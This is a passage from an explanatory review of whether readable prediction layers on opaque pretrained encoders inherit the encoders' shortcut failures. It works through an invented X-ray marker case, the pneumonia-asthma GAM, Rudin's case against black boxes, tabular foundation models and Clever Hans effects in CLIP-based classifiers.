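# Whether interpretable heads on opaque pretrained models inherit the models' hidden failures

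## Backbones, interpretable heads and what can be inherited

An interpretable head is a small prediction layer, with variables and weights that people can read, fitted on top of a large, opaque neural network. The network turns an input, such as a chest X-ray or a paragraph of text, into a long list of numbers. The head converts that list into a smaller set of named quantities and uses them to make a prediction. Engineers build systems this way because the combination seems to offer the accuracy of a large network and the readability of a small layer. Whether it does depends on what the head inherits from the network. For example, a network may have learned to detect a disease from an irrelevant mark on the image. The head might expose this mistake, or it might pass it on, labelled as a real medical sign.

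The large network is usually pretrained. Developers first train it on a task that often matters little in itself, such as filling in a missing word in a sentence, and then adapt it to the task they care about. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and warned that every model adapted from one inherits its defects. A readable head is a special case of adaptation, since its designers add it partly to see such defects.

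Developers can adapt a pretrained network, called the backbone or encoder, by fine-tuning it, which means training its weights further on the new task. They can also freeze its weights and train only a new layer on its output. The simplest such layer is a linear probe, a linear classifier with no constraint on its weights. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a tool for studying what happens inside a network. Linear probes are also the usual accuracy baseline for an interpretable head.

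Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, use a notation that fits most of these systems:

prediction = h(g(f(x)))

The backbone f turns the input x into a vector of numbers, g turns the vector into a set of scores that people are supposed to understand, and h turns the scores into a label. In a concept bottleneck model, each score estimates a concept that a person has specified, such as "bone spur" on a knee X-ray. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this design for modern networks. In a prototype network, g measures how closely parts of the input resemble stored feature vectors, which users see as patches of training images. In both designs, h is typically linear, often with most of its weights at zero.

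A different approach leaves the finished model alone and uses a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, such as a heatmap of the pixels that seem to have mattered. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against relying on these explanations. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. It can also mislead. In Rudin's example, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in her data. An explanation model that used race could therefore reproduce most of the predictions while misdescribing how the original model made them.

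Rudin's alternative is a model whose form is constrained so that it supplies its own explanation. Some of these models, such as a points table for a handful of patient records, are readable from the input onward. But she also counts a prototype layer on a deep image network as interpretable, because the model actually computes with the similarities it displays. Baniecki and Biecek object that these similarities compare vectors that are themselves opaque. Training the whole network under readability constraints, which is what "interpretable by design" means for large models, reduces this opacity but may not eliminate it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained this way and promises readability for specified kinds of explanation, but explicitly not for every part of the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable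 NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that all such models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods, because someone has to verify the claim that a model is inherently interpretable.

### Two links in every explanation

Rudin and her critics largely discuss different parts of the same system. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept bottleneck as a black-box concept extractor followed by a white-box inference layer. An explanation therefore has two links, one from the input to the concept scores and one from the scores to the prediction.

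The link from scores to prediction can be exact. If h is linear, the output for a class is

output = b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where p₁ to pₖ are the concept scores, the w's are the weights for that class and b is a constant. Each product is one concept's contribution, and the contributions and the constant add up to the output with nothing left over. Madsen and colleagues turn this into a test. The explanation should predict how the output will change when someone edits a score, before anyone runs the edited model. For a linear layer the prediction error is zero.

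The link from input to score has no such guarantee. The score pⱼ comes from f and g, and f may contain billions of weights. A user sees a number and a name, and the arithmetic above would hold even if the name were wrong. Madsen and colleagues imagine a score named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The reported contribution of "sports" correctly predicts the effect of editing the score, so the explanation describes the computation accurately but misdescribes what the score encodes. This is usually called leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information about the label beyond what its name means.

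Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility helps to keep the matter straight. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. A familiar medical word beside a correct diagnosis is highly plausible, and adds nothing to faithfulness. (Usage varies. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a concept layer faithful when its scores match the true concepts on the task's own data, which is a condition on the link from input to score alone.)

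One can check that link by comparing the scores with human annotations on images held back from training. Koh and colleagues recommend this because editing a concept score makes sense only if the score tracks the concept. They add in a footnote that if the held-back images are skewed, a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still achieve high concept accuracy. Label accuracy is even weaker evidence because, as Schmalwasser and colleagues point out, h learns to use whatever information the scores carry, whether or not it matches their names.

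### What a head cannot recover

A head on a frozen backbone receives information about the input only through f. Suppose the backbone gives two different inputs the same vector, so that f(x) = f(x′). Then the concept scores are equal, g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)), and so are the predictions, h(g(f(x))) = h(g(f(x′))). The explanations are also equal, since they consist of scores and weights. If x shows a diseased lung and x′ a healthy one, the system is wrong about one of them. Getting both right requires changing f or giving the head information that does not pass through f. Better concept names, a sparser head or more data to train the head will not help.

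Identical features are the extreme case. For a linear probe with weight vector w, the outputs for two inputs x and x′ differ by at most ‖w‖ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, the length of the weight vector times the distance between the two feature vectors. A probe can still separate two inputs that the backbone places very close together, but it needs large weights to do so, and large weights also amplify noise.

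Mapping different inputs to the same representation can be useful. A network that recognises objects, for example, should ignore the direction of the light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, note that once one stage of a feedforward network has done this to two inputs, later stages cannot recover the difference. They also construct pairs of inputs whose representations nearly match in real networks. Losing a difference between inputs is a problem when the task depends on it, and whoever pretrained the backbone may not have had that task in mind.

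For inherited failure, the most important distinction is between relevant features and shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites a pneumonia detector that learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. A test set from the same source as the training data cannot reveal such a rule, because the shortcut works there too. Revealing it requires a shifted test set, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

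A backbone can discard the relevant feature. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero-Flow Encoders* that common pretraining objectives are prone to pick up superficial patterns, such as a watermark, and miss the content of the image. A backbone can also blend the relevant feature with a shortcut, or keep the two apart. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks whose predictions rely on a shortcut often still represent the relevant feature well.

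### The marker example

An invented case shows how much hangs on this. A hospital wants to detect a lung disease that always produces an opacity, a pale patch on the X-ray, and never occurs without one. Some images also carry a marker, a small metal letter that technicians place beside the patient. Write 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The system has a single concept score, which its designers have named "opacity", but what it computes is

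"opacity" = 0.8 × marker + 0.2 × true opacity

and the head predicts disease when the score exceeds 0.5. In the training images the marker agrees with the disease 95% of the time. With 1,000 images, half of them diseased, and the exceptions split evenly, the counts are as follows. The last column gives the counts when the marker is random.

| True opacity and disease | Marker | "Opacity" score | Prediction | Training images | Marker random |
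|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.0 | Disease (right) | 475 | 250 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 | Healthy (wrong) | 25 | 250 |
| No | Yes | 0.8 | Disease (wrong) | 25 | 250 |
| No | No | 0.0 | Healthy (right) | 475 | 250 |

Accuracy is 95% on images like those in training and 50%, or chance, when the marker is random. Every explanation reads "opacity" in both settings, even for a clear lung with a metal letter beside it. The prediction always follows exactly from the score. An audit of the concept score might not help, because a score above 0.5 agrees with true opacity 95% of the time on held-out images from the same hospital. This is the situation in Koh and colleagues' footnote. To correct the prediction by setting the score to 0, a radiologist would first have to read the X-ray and notice that the lung is clear.

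In this simplified example, a more flexible head could correct the errors. The four combinations of marker and opacity give four different scores, so a rule that predicted disease at 0.2 and 1.0 and health at 0 and 0.8 would always be right. No single threshold can do this, because a marker without opacity scores higher than opacity without a marker. But the rule is hard to call readable, since its prediction changes from disease to health and back as the score rises from 0.2 to 1.0, and modest noise in the score would make it unreliable. If the backbone had output the marker alone, even this rule would be impossible, because a diseased and a healthy lung with the same marker would have the same representation. The argument about f(x) = f(x′) would then apply in full.

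If the backbone instead outputs the marker and true opacity as two separate numbers, a head that puts all its weight on opacity classifies every image in both sets correctly. The backbone still contains the shortcut, but the system no longer depends on it.

A trained head may still rely on the marker even if it could ignore it. Suppose the backbone's opacity feature is right in only 90% of images, with errors unrelated to the marker's. When the two features disagree, the marker is more often right in the training data, so the most accurate head follows the marker. That head scores 95% on ordinary images and 50% when the marker is random, while a head that used only opacity would score 90% on both.

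A probe's reliance on shortcuts also depends on the scale of the features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse linear probes that training pushes towards the smallest weights that fit the data. A feature recorded on a scale five times larger needs a fifth of the weight, and because the penalty is on the squared weight, it adds a twenty-fifth as much to the penalty. With many noisy features available, such a probe can use a large-scale shortcut for most of the training images and fit the exceptions using chance patterns in the noise. Their remedy is to rescale the features before fitting the probe, so that every direction in the feature space has the same variance.

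### Three counts for judging a system

Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation matches the computation. The link from scores to prediction is often exact by construction, so most of the doubt is about the link from input to score. A system can do perfectly on the first link and badly on the second, as the blended version of the marker example does.

Accuracy cost is the accuracy a system loses by being readable. For a head on a frozen backbone, the natural comparison is a linear probe on the same backbone. For a model trained under constraints from the start, it is an unconstrained model with the same training budget. Rudin denies that readability has to reduce accuracy, especially where the data already consist of meaningful variables. A lower accuracy cost does not always mean a better system. In the 90% version of the example, the head that uses only opacity is five points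 less accurate than a probe that relies on the marker, but the head is plainly the better system.

Exposure to shortcuts is how much the system's predictions depend on misleading features that the backbone has learned. The direct measure is the drop in accuracy from an ordinary test set to a shifted one, which is 45 points for the blended score. Comparing this drop with the drop for a linear probe on the same backbone suggests whether the readable layer has reduced the dependence or only inherited it. To measure the drop, someone has to suspect a particular shortcut and collect images in which it fails, and an explanation that is always "opacity" gives them no reason to suspect one.

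## A pneumonia risk model readable from input to output

The doubt in the marker example was about the step from an image to a score named "opacity". Some models have no such step because their inputs are already named measurements, such as a patient's age or temperature. They are a useful comparison for systems with opaque backbones, since they have no unreadable encoder that could cause their mistakes. The best-known example is a model that predicted pneumonia deaths and learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk.

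### Curves that add up to a prediction

A generalized additive model (GAM) has one curve for each input. To make a prediction, it looks up the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds the heights to a constant b. The version used for pneumonia, called a GA2M, also has terms for some pairs of inputs:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + the chosen pair terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Logistic regression is the special case where there are no pair terms and every curve is a straight line. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is on the log-odds scale, and the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of −2.2 means about 10%.

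The fitting procedure builds the curves from many small decision trees, each using only one input. It then ranks all pairs of inputs by how well they account for the remaining errors and adds terms for the best few. It shifts every term to average zero over the training patients, so a positive height means that a value raises the predicted risk above the baseline.

A line graph shows each one-input term, and a heat map shows each pair term. Each graph describes its term completely, because the term depends only on the inputs shown. A reader could therefore compute any prediction by hand from the full set of graphs. This is why people say that the graphs are the model, whereas a post-hoc explanation only approximates one.

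### The asthma term

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted a GA2M to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. They had records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the rest. The model has 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs, such as age, medical history and laboratory results, and one for each of 10 pairs of inputs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. They also built a larger model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

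The table gives the AUC for both tasks. On the pneumonia task, the AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
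| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

So on these data, readability reduced accuracy little, if at all. The differences are small, though, and the table omits neural networks from an earlier study, which had beaten logistic regression on the same pneumonia data by about 0.02, slightly more than the GA2M did.

The asthma pattern first came to light in that earlier study, in the mid-1990s. One system learned if-then rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthma patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they did better than the average patient. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what else needed correcting (pregnant women, for example, might also have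 received more aggressive care), so they chose logistic regression instead.

The GA2M again learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, and its asthma graph shows this plainly. The pattern is an unusual shortcut. It would hold on any test set from the same hospitals, because asthma patients there received the same care. It would fail once a hospital used the predictions to decide who receives that care, because sending asthma patients home as low-risk would take away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

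A clinician can delete the asthma term or redraw it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the term contributes −0.3 and everything else adds up to −1.2. The predicted risk is then 18%. Deleting the term raises it to 23%, and redrawing it at +0.3 raises it to 29%. Because the terms average zero, a deletion introduces no overall bias into the predictions. But the data offer little help in choosing between 0 and +0.3, since they say little about asthma patients who went without intensive care. The edit would probably also lower the AUC on the original test set, where the shortcut works. (Engineers have tried similar edits on the named concepts of neural networks, with more complications.)

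The asthma graph is weaker evidence for the value of readability than the other findings, because Caruana and colleagues already knew what to look for. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which no one had noticed in the earlier study. The team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but did not confirm it. An odd graph for heart rate led them to discover that no patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120, apparently because anything in that range was considered normal and recorded as 0.

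These are anecdotes about expert readers, and the paper includes no experiment on whether clinicians would find such terms unprompted. The readmission model is also large, with more than 4,000 terms. The paper illustrates it with the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, and a reader who sees only those terms can easily miss a shortcut.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

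Rudin extends the argument from one hospital model to high-stakes decisions in general. She denies that a model has to lose accuracy to be readable, partly because of her own experience working on electrical failures in New York. Algorithms there differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results and then repair the data brought much larger gains.

Rudin's most famous example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. People type in the answers, so a model that needs more of them leaves more room for mistakes. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. But the example is better evidence against secrecy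 than against complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

She also gives a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. On a finite dataset, many different models usually come close to the best accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and the larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a readable model. She presents this as a conjecture about real datasets. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform.

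The proposal depends on which models count as "equally accurate" at the time. The Rashomon set contains the models whose accuracy is within some margin of the best model's, so readable models can drop out of the set when a better black box is developed.

### Correlated inputs

The same abundance of good models also makes a model harder to interpret. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) focuses mainly on inputs that carry overlapping information. If a sum of other curves can approximate one curve, fitting can move part of an effect from one term to another with little change in the predictions.

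If the pneumonia data also recorded whether a patient used an inhaler, and exactly the patients with asthma did, the two models below would make identical predictions.

| | Asthma term | Inhaler term | Total for an asthma patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Model B | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Model A looks wrong to any doctor. In Model B, asthma raises the risk, as it should, and the inhaler looks like a treatment that works, so a clinician might approve both of Model B's graphs. Deleting its asthma term would make the underestimate worse, because that term raises the predicted risk. An effect could be split across inputs in the same way in the real dataset, which includes wheezing and chronic lung disease alongside asthma.

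Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated data in which the outcome depends directly on three inputs. Replacing one of the three with a correlated input that has no direct effect raised the typical prediction error only from 0.528 to 0.539, but produced a different set of curves. Penalising correlation between the curves does not fully solve the problem, because they can still be related in nonlinear ways. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one.

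The plots are still faithful, because the terms of Model A and Model B describe exactly what each model computes. But a reader who checks one graph at a time is less likely to spot a shortcut. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) also argues that the heat maps of pair terms are often too irregular to compare with medical or other expert knowledge, and replaces each with a single smooth bump. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GA2Ms.

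### Where the meaningful inputs come from

An additive model of an X-ray would need a curve for the brightness of every pixel, but each curve would mean very little because a slight movement of the patient puts a different part of the body at that pixel. Tokens, the word fragments that language models process, have a similar problem because their meaning depends on the words around them. Rudin accepts that sparse models of pixels make no sense, so she uses prototype networks for images.

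Seven of the pneumonia model's inputs, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs, are findings that someone had already extracted from an X-ray. If a metal marker had influenced that person, the model's graphs would not have shown it. The model is readable from its inputs onward, and a system for raw images has to get those inputs from either an ordinary backbone or an encoder trained to be interpretable.

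### Tabular foundation models

Additive models now face much stronger competition on tables of meaningful inputs than they did in 2015. TabPFN and its rivals are tabular foundation models, large networks that can make predictions on a new dataset without further training. Developers pretrained the original TabPFN on artificial tables. A user gives the network labelled rows from the new dataset along with the rows to predict, and it predicts them in a single pass.

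*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public benchmark of 51 datasets that ranks models by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91% of comparisons. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used modern version of the GA2M. The ratings below come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), and the last column is calculated from them with the Elo formula.

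| Model | Type | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 98% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 97% |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1,626 | 89% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 71% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | Additive model | 1,254 | – |
| TabPFN-v2 | Foundation model | 1,246 | 49% |
| Random forest, default | Trees | 1,000 | 19% |
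| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | Linear | 988 | 18% |

The near-tie with TabPFN-v2 makes the EBM look stronger than it is, because that version of TabPFN accepts only small datasets. On the 33 datasets within its limits, Erickson and colleagues found TabPFN-v2 far ahead of the other models. Choosing a readable model therefore means accepting less accuracy on this benchmark, and the gap has grown quickly. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so they don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing the EBM.

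The benchmark does not rule out Rudin's position, for two reasons. It compares models on fixed datasets, without the cycle of reading results and improving the data that she considers decisive. It also excludes data with distribution shifts, so any accuracy a model gains by exploiting something like the asthma pattern counts fully toward its score.

Results on medical data are mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scores slightly higher than boosted trees on small diabetes and heart disease datasets, but the differences are within the spread of the results. It scores lower than boosted trees on two large intensive-care databases, with 0.792 against 0.819 on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other.

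An opaque model can also help build a readable one. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN to find which combinations of inputs matter and added these to an EBM as extra terms. On a collection of small regression datasets, the resulting model had an average rank of 2.26, behind TabPFN at 1.63 but ahead of boosted trees at 3.30. TabPFN influences which terms enter the model but isn't used to make the final predictions. However, some of the chosen terms combine three inputs, so they can't be shown on a single heat map.

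Explaining a foundation model directly is slow, because the model does most of its computation at prediction time. *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* reports a test with TabICL, a model of the same kind, on a table of 1,000 rows. The test used permutation importance, which shuffles one input at a time and measures how much accuracy drops. It needed 26 times as many predictions as an ordinary run and took 104 seconds on a laptop. That is tolerable for a single run, but computing Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs, soon takes a lot of computing time.

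Permutation importance would also have helped little with asthma. It measures the size of an input's influence but not its direction, and a doctor would expect asthma to matter in pneumonia. To see that the model treats asthma as protective, the doctor would need a plot of how predictions change with the input. For TabPFN, making that plot takes another round of predictions and gives an approximate summary, while the EBM's own asthma graph is available as soon as training ends.

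## Chest X-rays and CLIP: shortcuts in pretrained encoders

Unlike the pneumonia model, an image classifier usually gets its inputs from a pretrained encoder and may inherit shortcuts from it. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in several popular encoders and traced them into simple classifiers built on those encoders. The detailed results below are from an earlier version, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024).

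Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching him. Researchers use his name for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons. The encoders are "unsupervised", meaning developers trained them without labels for the final task.

### How BiLRP divides up a similarity

To find the shortcuts, Kauffmann's team used BiLRP, a method from Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*. It explains why an encoder gives two images similar vectors, and it needs neither a classifier nor labels. The similarity is the dot product of the two vectors:

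similarity = f₁(x)f₁(x′) + f₂(x)f₂(x′) + …

where fₖ(x) is the k-th number in the encoder's output for image x. An older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), can explain each of these numbers separately. It starts from the number and works backwards through the network, dividing the value at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. At the input, every region of the image ends up with a share of fₖ(x). BiLRP multiplies the shares from the two images and adds up the results:

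contribution of regions i and j = Σₖ (share of fₖ(x) from region i) × (share of fₖ(x′) from region j)

Here is an invented example with two features and two regions.

| Region | Feature 1, first X-ray | Feature 1, second X-ray | Feature 2, first X-ray | Feature 2, second X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed text | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lungs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The similarity is 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. The text in the first image paired with the text in the second contributes 3 × 2 = 6. The lungs in the first image contribute 1 × 2 = 2 when paired with the lungs in the second, and the remaining 2 when paired with the text. So 60% of the similarity comes from text alone. Real images have too many pairs of pixels to show, so the method combines pixels into patches and draws lines between the pairs of patches that contribute most.

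A linear classifier depends directly on these similarities. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that one can write the output of a linear support vector machine, the type of classifier they used for X-rays, in two equivalent ways:

output = w · f(x) + θ = α₁ (f(x) · f(x₁)) + … + αₙ (f(x) · f(xₙ)) + θ

The first form is the usual weighted sum of features. The second compares the new image with the training images x₁ to xₙ, where α is positive for training images of one class, negative for the other and zero for images that don't affect the score. If two COVID-19 X-rays are similar mainly because of their lettering, a new X-ray with the same lettering will also score higher for COVID-19.

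Since BiLRP is a post-hoc method, its pictures could misdescribe the network, and the accuracy figures on shifted test sets are stronger evidence.

### COVID-19 and the text on X-rays

Early in the pandemic there were few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and researchers filled out their datasets with older images. To simulate this, Kauffmann and colleagues combined two sources. A GitHub collection drawn from many places supplied 342 images with COVID-19 and 193 without. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 images without COVID-19, all taken at one hospital between 1992 and 2015.

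The encoder was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and captions. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. The table shows how the linear classifier did on new patients. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on patients with COVID-19 and the accuracy on patients without it.

| Test images | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
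|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH only | 100% (no COVID-19 cases) | 0% |

All the false positives came from the GitHub images. The 40% false positive rate represents 10 of only 25 GitHub images without COVID-19 in the test set, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. But the overall score is clearly misleading, because a rule that called every GitHub image COVID-19 and every NIH image healthy would have reached a balanced accuracy of 82% on this test set.

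BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP matched pairs of COVID-19 X-rays by the text printed on them. LRP heatmaps showed that the classifier also depended on this text. It counted annotations in the positive images as evidence for COVID-19, and annotations in the upper right corner, where the NIH images typically had them, as evidence against it. GitHub images without COVID-19 had different annotations, so they lacked this evidence for the negative class.

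The training data also contributed to the failure. In the training set, 94% of the images without COVID-19 came from the NIH and every image with COVID-19 came from GitHub, so training strongly favored a head that used any sign of the source. No other encoder was tested on the X-rays, so it is unknown how much one less sensitive to text would have helped. BiLRP provides evidence that the encoder was already sensitive to text before the head was trained.

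### Trucks with logos and fish with people

The experiments on ordinary photographs do compare encoders. Kauffmann and colleagues used CLIP, two encoders that learn from images alone (SimCLR and Barlow Twins), and a supervised network of the same architecture trained on the labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. On top of each, they trained one linear classifier for eight kinds of truck and another for sixteen kinds of fish, all ImageNet classes.

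Some of the garbage trucks in ImageNet have a text logo in the lower left corner. BiLRP showed that CLIP used this logo to match garbage trucks, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the truck. To test whether this mattered, the researchers inserted a similar logo into every truck image, so that it no longer indicated the class. In the fish images, BiLRP showed that all three unsupervised encoders responded to the person holding the fish, CLIP mainly to the face and the other two to the body. The researchers therefore tested the classifiers on fish images with people in them, reweighting the classes so that the presence of a person was less predictive of the class.

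| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck result is convincing because the logo was the only change to the images and only CLIP lost much accuracy. CLIP's errors also went in the expected direction. In 55% of them, it classified another kind of truck as a garbage truck, compared with less than 15% of the other encoders' errors. The drop in CLIP's accuracy was modest, though, at 18 of the 400 test images.

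The fish result is weaker than it first appears. SimCLR fell from 82.2% on the full set to 78.6% on images with people, but it did no better on images without them. Every encoder scored lower on both subsets than on the full set. This could not happen if the subsets only split the same test in two, so part of the drop must come from the change in class weighting. Only Barlow Twins did worse with people than without, by 5.5 points. The errors do support a shortcut in both SimCLR and Barlow Twins. More than 70% of their mistakes were guesses of one of the six classes that most often include people, such as tench and sturgeon, compared with 55% for the supervised network. The supervised network also had an advantage because it had already been trained on these same fish classes.

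All these heads were linear, so using a simple head did not stop the encoder's shortcuts from affecting predictions. The experiments did not include concept or prototype heads. A concept head would add named scores and often limit the number of weights, and either might change how much the shortcuts affect predictions.

PatchCore, a program for finding defects in manufactured products, is the closest thing in the paper to a prototype head. It uses a frozen pretrained encoder to compute feature vectors for patches of normal products, stores them, and compares each patch of a new image with the nearest stored one. The image's score is the largest of these distances. After a switch to a better way of shrinking the images, which smooths out fine pixel noise, PatchCore's F1 score, a measure that combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. For toothbrushes it fell from 0.89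 to 0.64, possibly because the encoder responds strongly to the pattern of the bristles and weakly to a thin bent bristle. Comparing new images with stored examples therefore does not by itself protect a system from its encoder's weaknesses, at least in defect detection.

### Training objective or training data

Kauffmann and colleagues think that encoders respond to logos and people more because of the training objective, the task that the encoder learns to perform, than because of the data.

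SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar vectors to two versions of the same image, altered by changes such as random cropping and recolouring. A large person in the middle of the photograph tends to remain after cropping, so the encoder can match the two versions using the person alone, and also representing the fish helps little. A logo in the corner is often cropped out, which would explain why these encoders ignore it. CLIP is trained to pick out an image's caption from many others, and printed words and faces often help with this.

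On this account, the training objective amplifies some features and suppresses others, so more images of the same kind would not necessarily help. An encoder can also make a shortcut possible without having learned anything false. Representing people is useful for many tasks, but it becomes a problem when the fish features are weak and the presence of a person happens to predict the species.

The argument fits the results, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the training objective. CLIP was trained on different images as well as a different task, and the study didn't compare models trained with the same objective on different datasets. The encoder's bias toward certain features could also harm the truck and COVID-19 classifiers only if there was a correlation in their own training data.

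Chen, Raj and colleagues use "catastrophic inheritance" to mean the harm that flaws in pretraining data cause in later tasks (*On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, 2024). They group the flaws into low quality (such as duplicates and wrong labels), skewed distributions and unethical content. In an experiment they cite, wrong labels in the pretraining data always reduced accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of later data, but reduced it on familiar data only when more than 10% of the labels were wrong. They also warn that fine-tuning may hide an inherited flaw without removing it.

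Their formal definition includes the pretraining algorithm as well as the data, so the two positions are compatible. In practice, they differ on what a developer should fix. Removing bad images and captions would not stop CLIP from using a correctly transcribed logo, because the logo helps to identify the caption.

### Removing text-sensitive features from CLIP

If the shortcut is in the encoder, developers can try to remove it there. Kauffmann and colleagues took an early layer of CLIP and deleted the feature maps that responded most strongly to text. (A feature map records where in the image a particular pattern occurs.) They then retested the truck classifier.

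| Feature maps removed | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps raised accuracy with the logo to 85.0%, with no loss on ordinary images, so CLIP still had the information it needed to tell the trucks apart. But the repair depends on knowing about the shortcut. Accuracy on ordinary images is almost the same whether one map or ten are removed, so a developer without logo images would not have known how many to remove. Removing 20 left accuracy both with and without the logo about four points below the original model's accuracy on ordinary images.

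Similarly, blurring every image before it reaches PatchCore's encoder raised the F1 score under the new resizing method from 0.85 to 0.96. The paper reports no such fix for PubMedCLIP.

A repair inside the encoder can benefit every classifier that uses it, whereas a repair in the head has to be repeated for each task. But some of those tasks may need the feature that the encoder repair suppresses. For example, a version of CLIP that is less sensitive to text might be worse at reading road signs.

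### Hospital signatures in newer encoders

CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins date from 2020 and 2021. Some of the most thorough tests of newer encoders come from pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so each hospital's images have a recognisable look. A classifier can use that look as a shortcut, as the pneumonia detector did with metal tokens.

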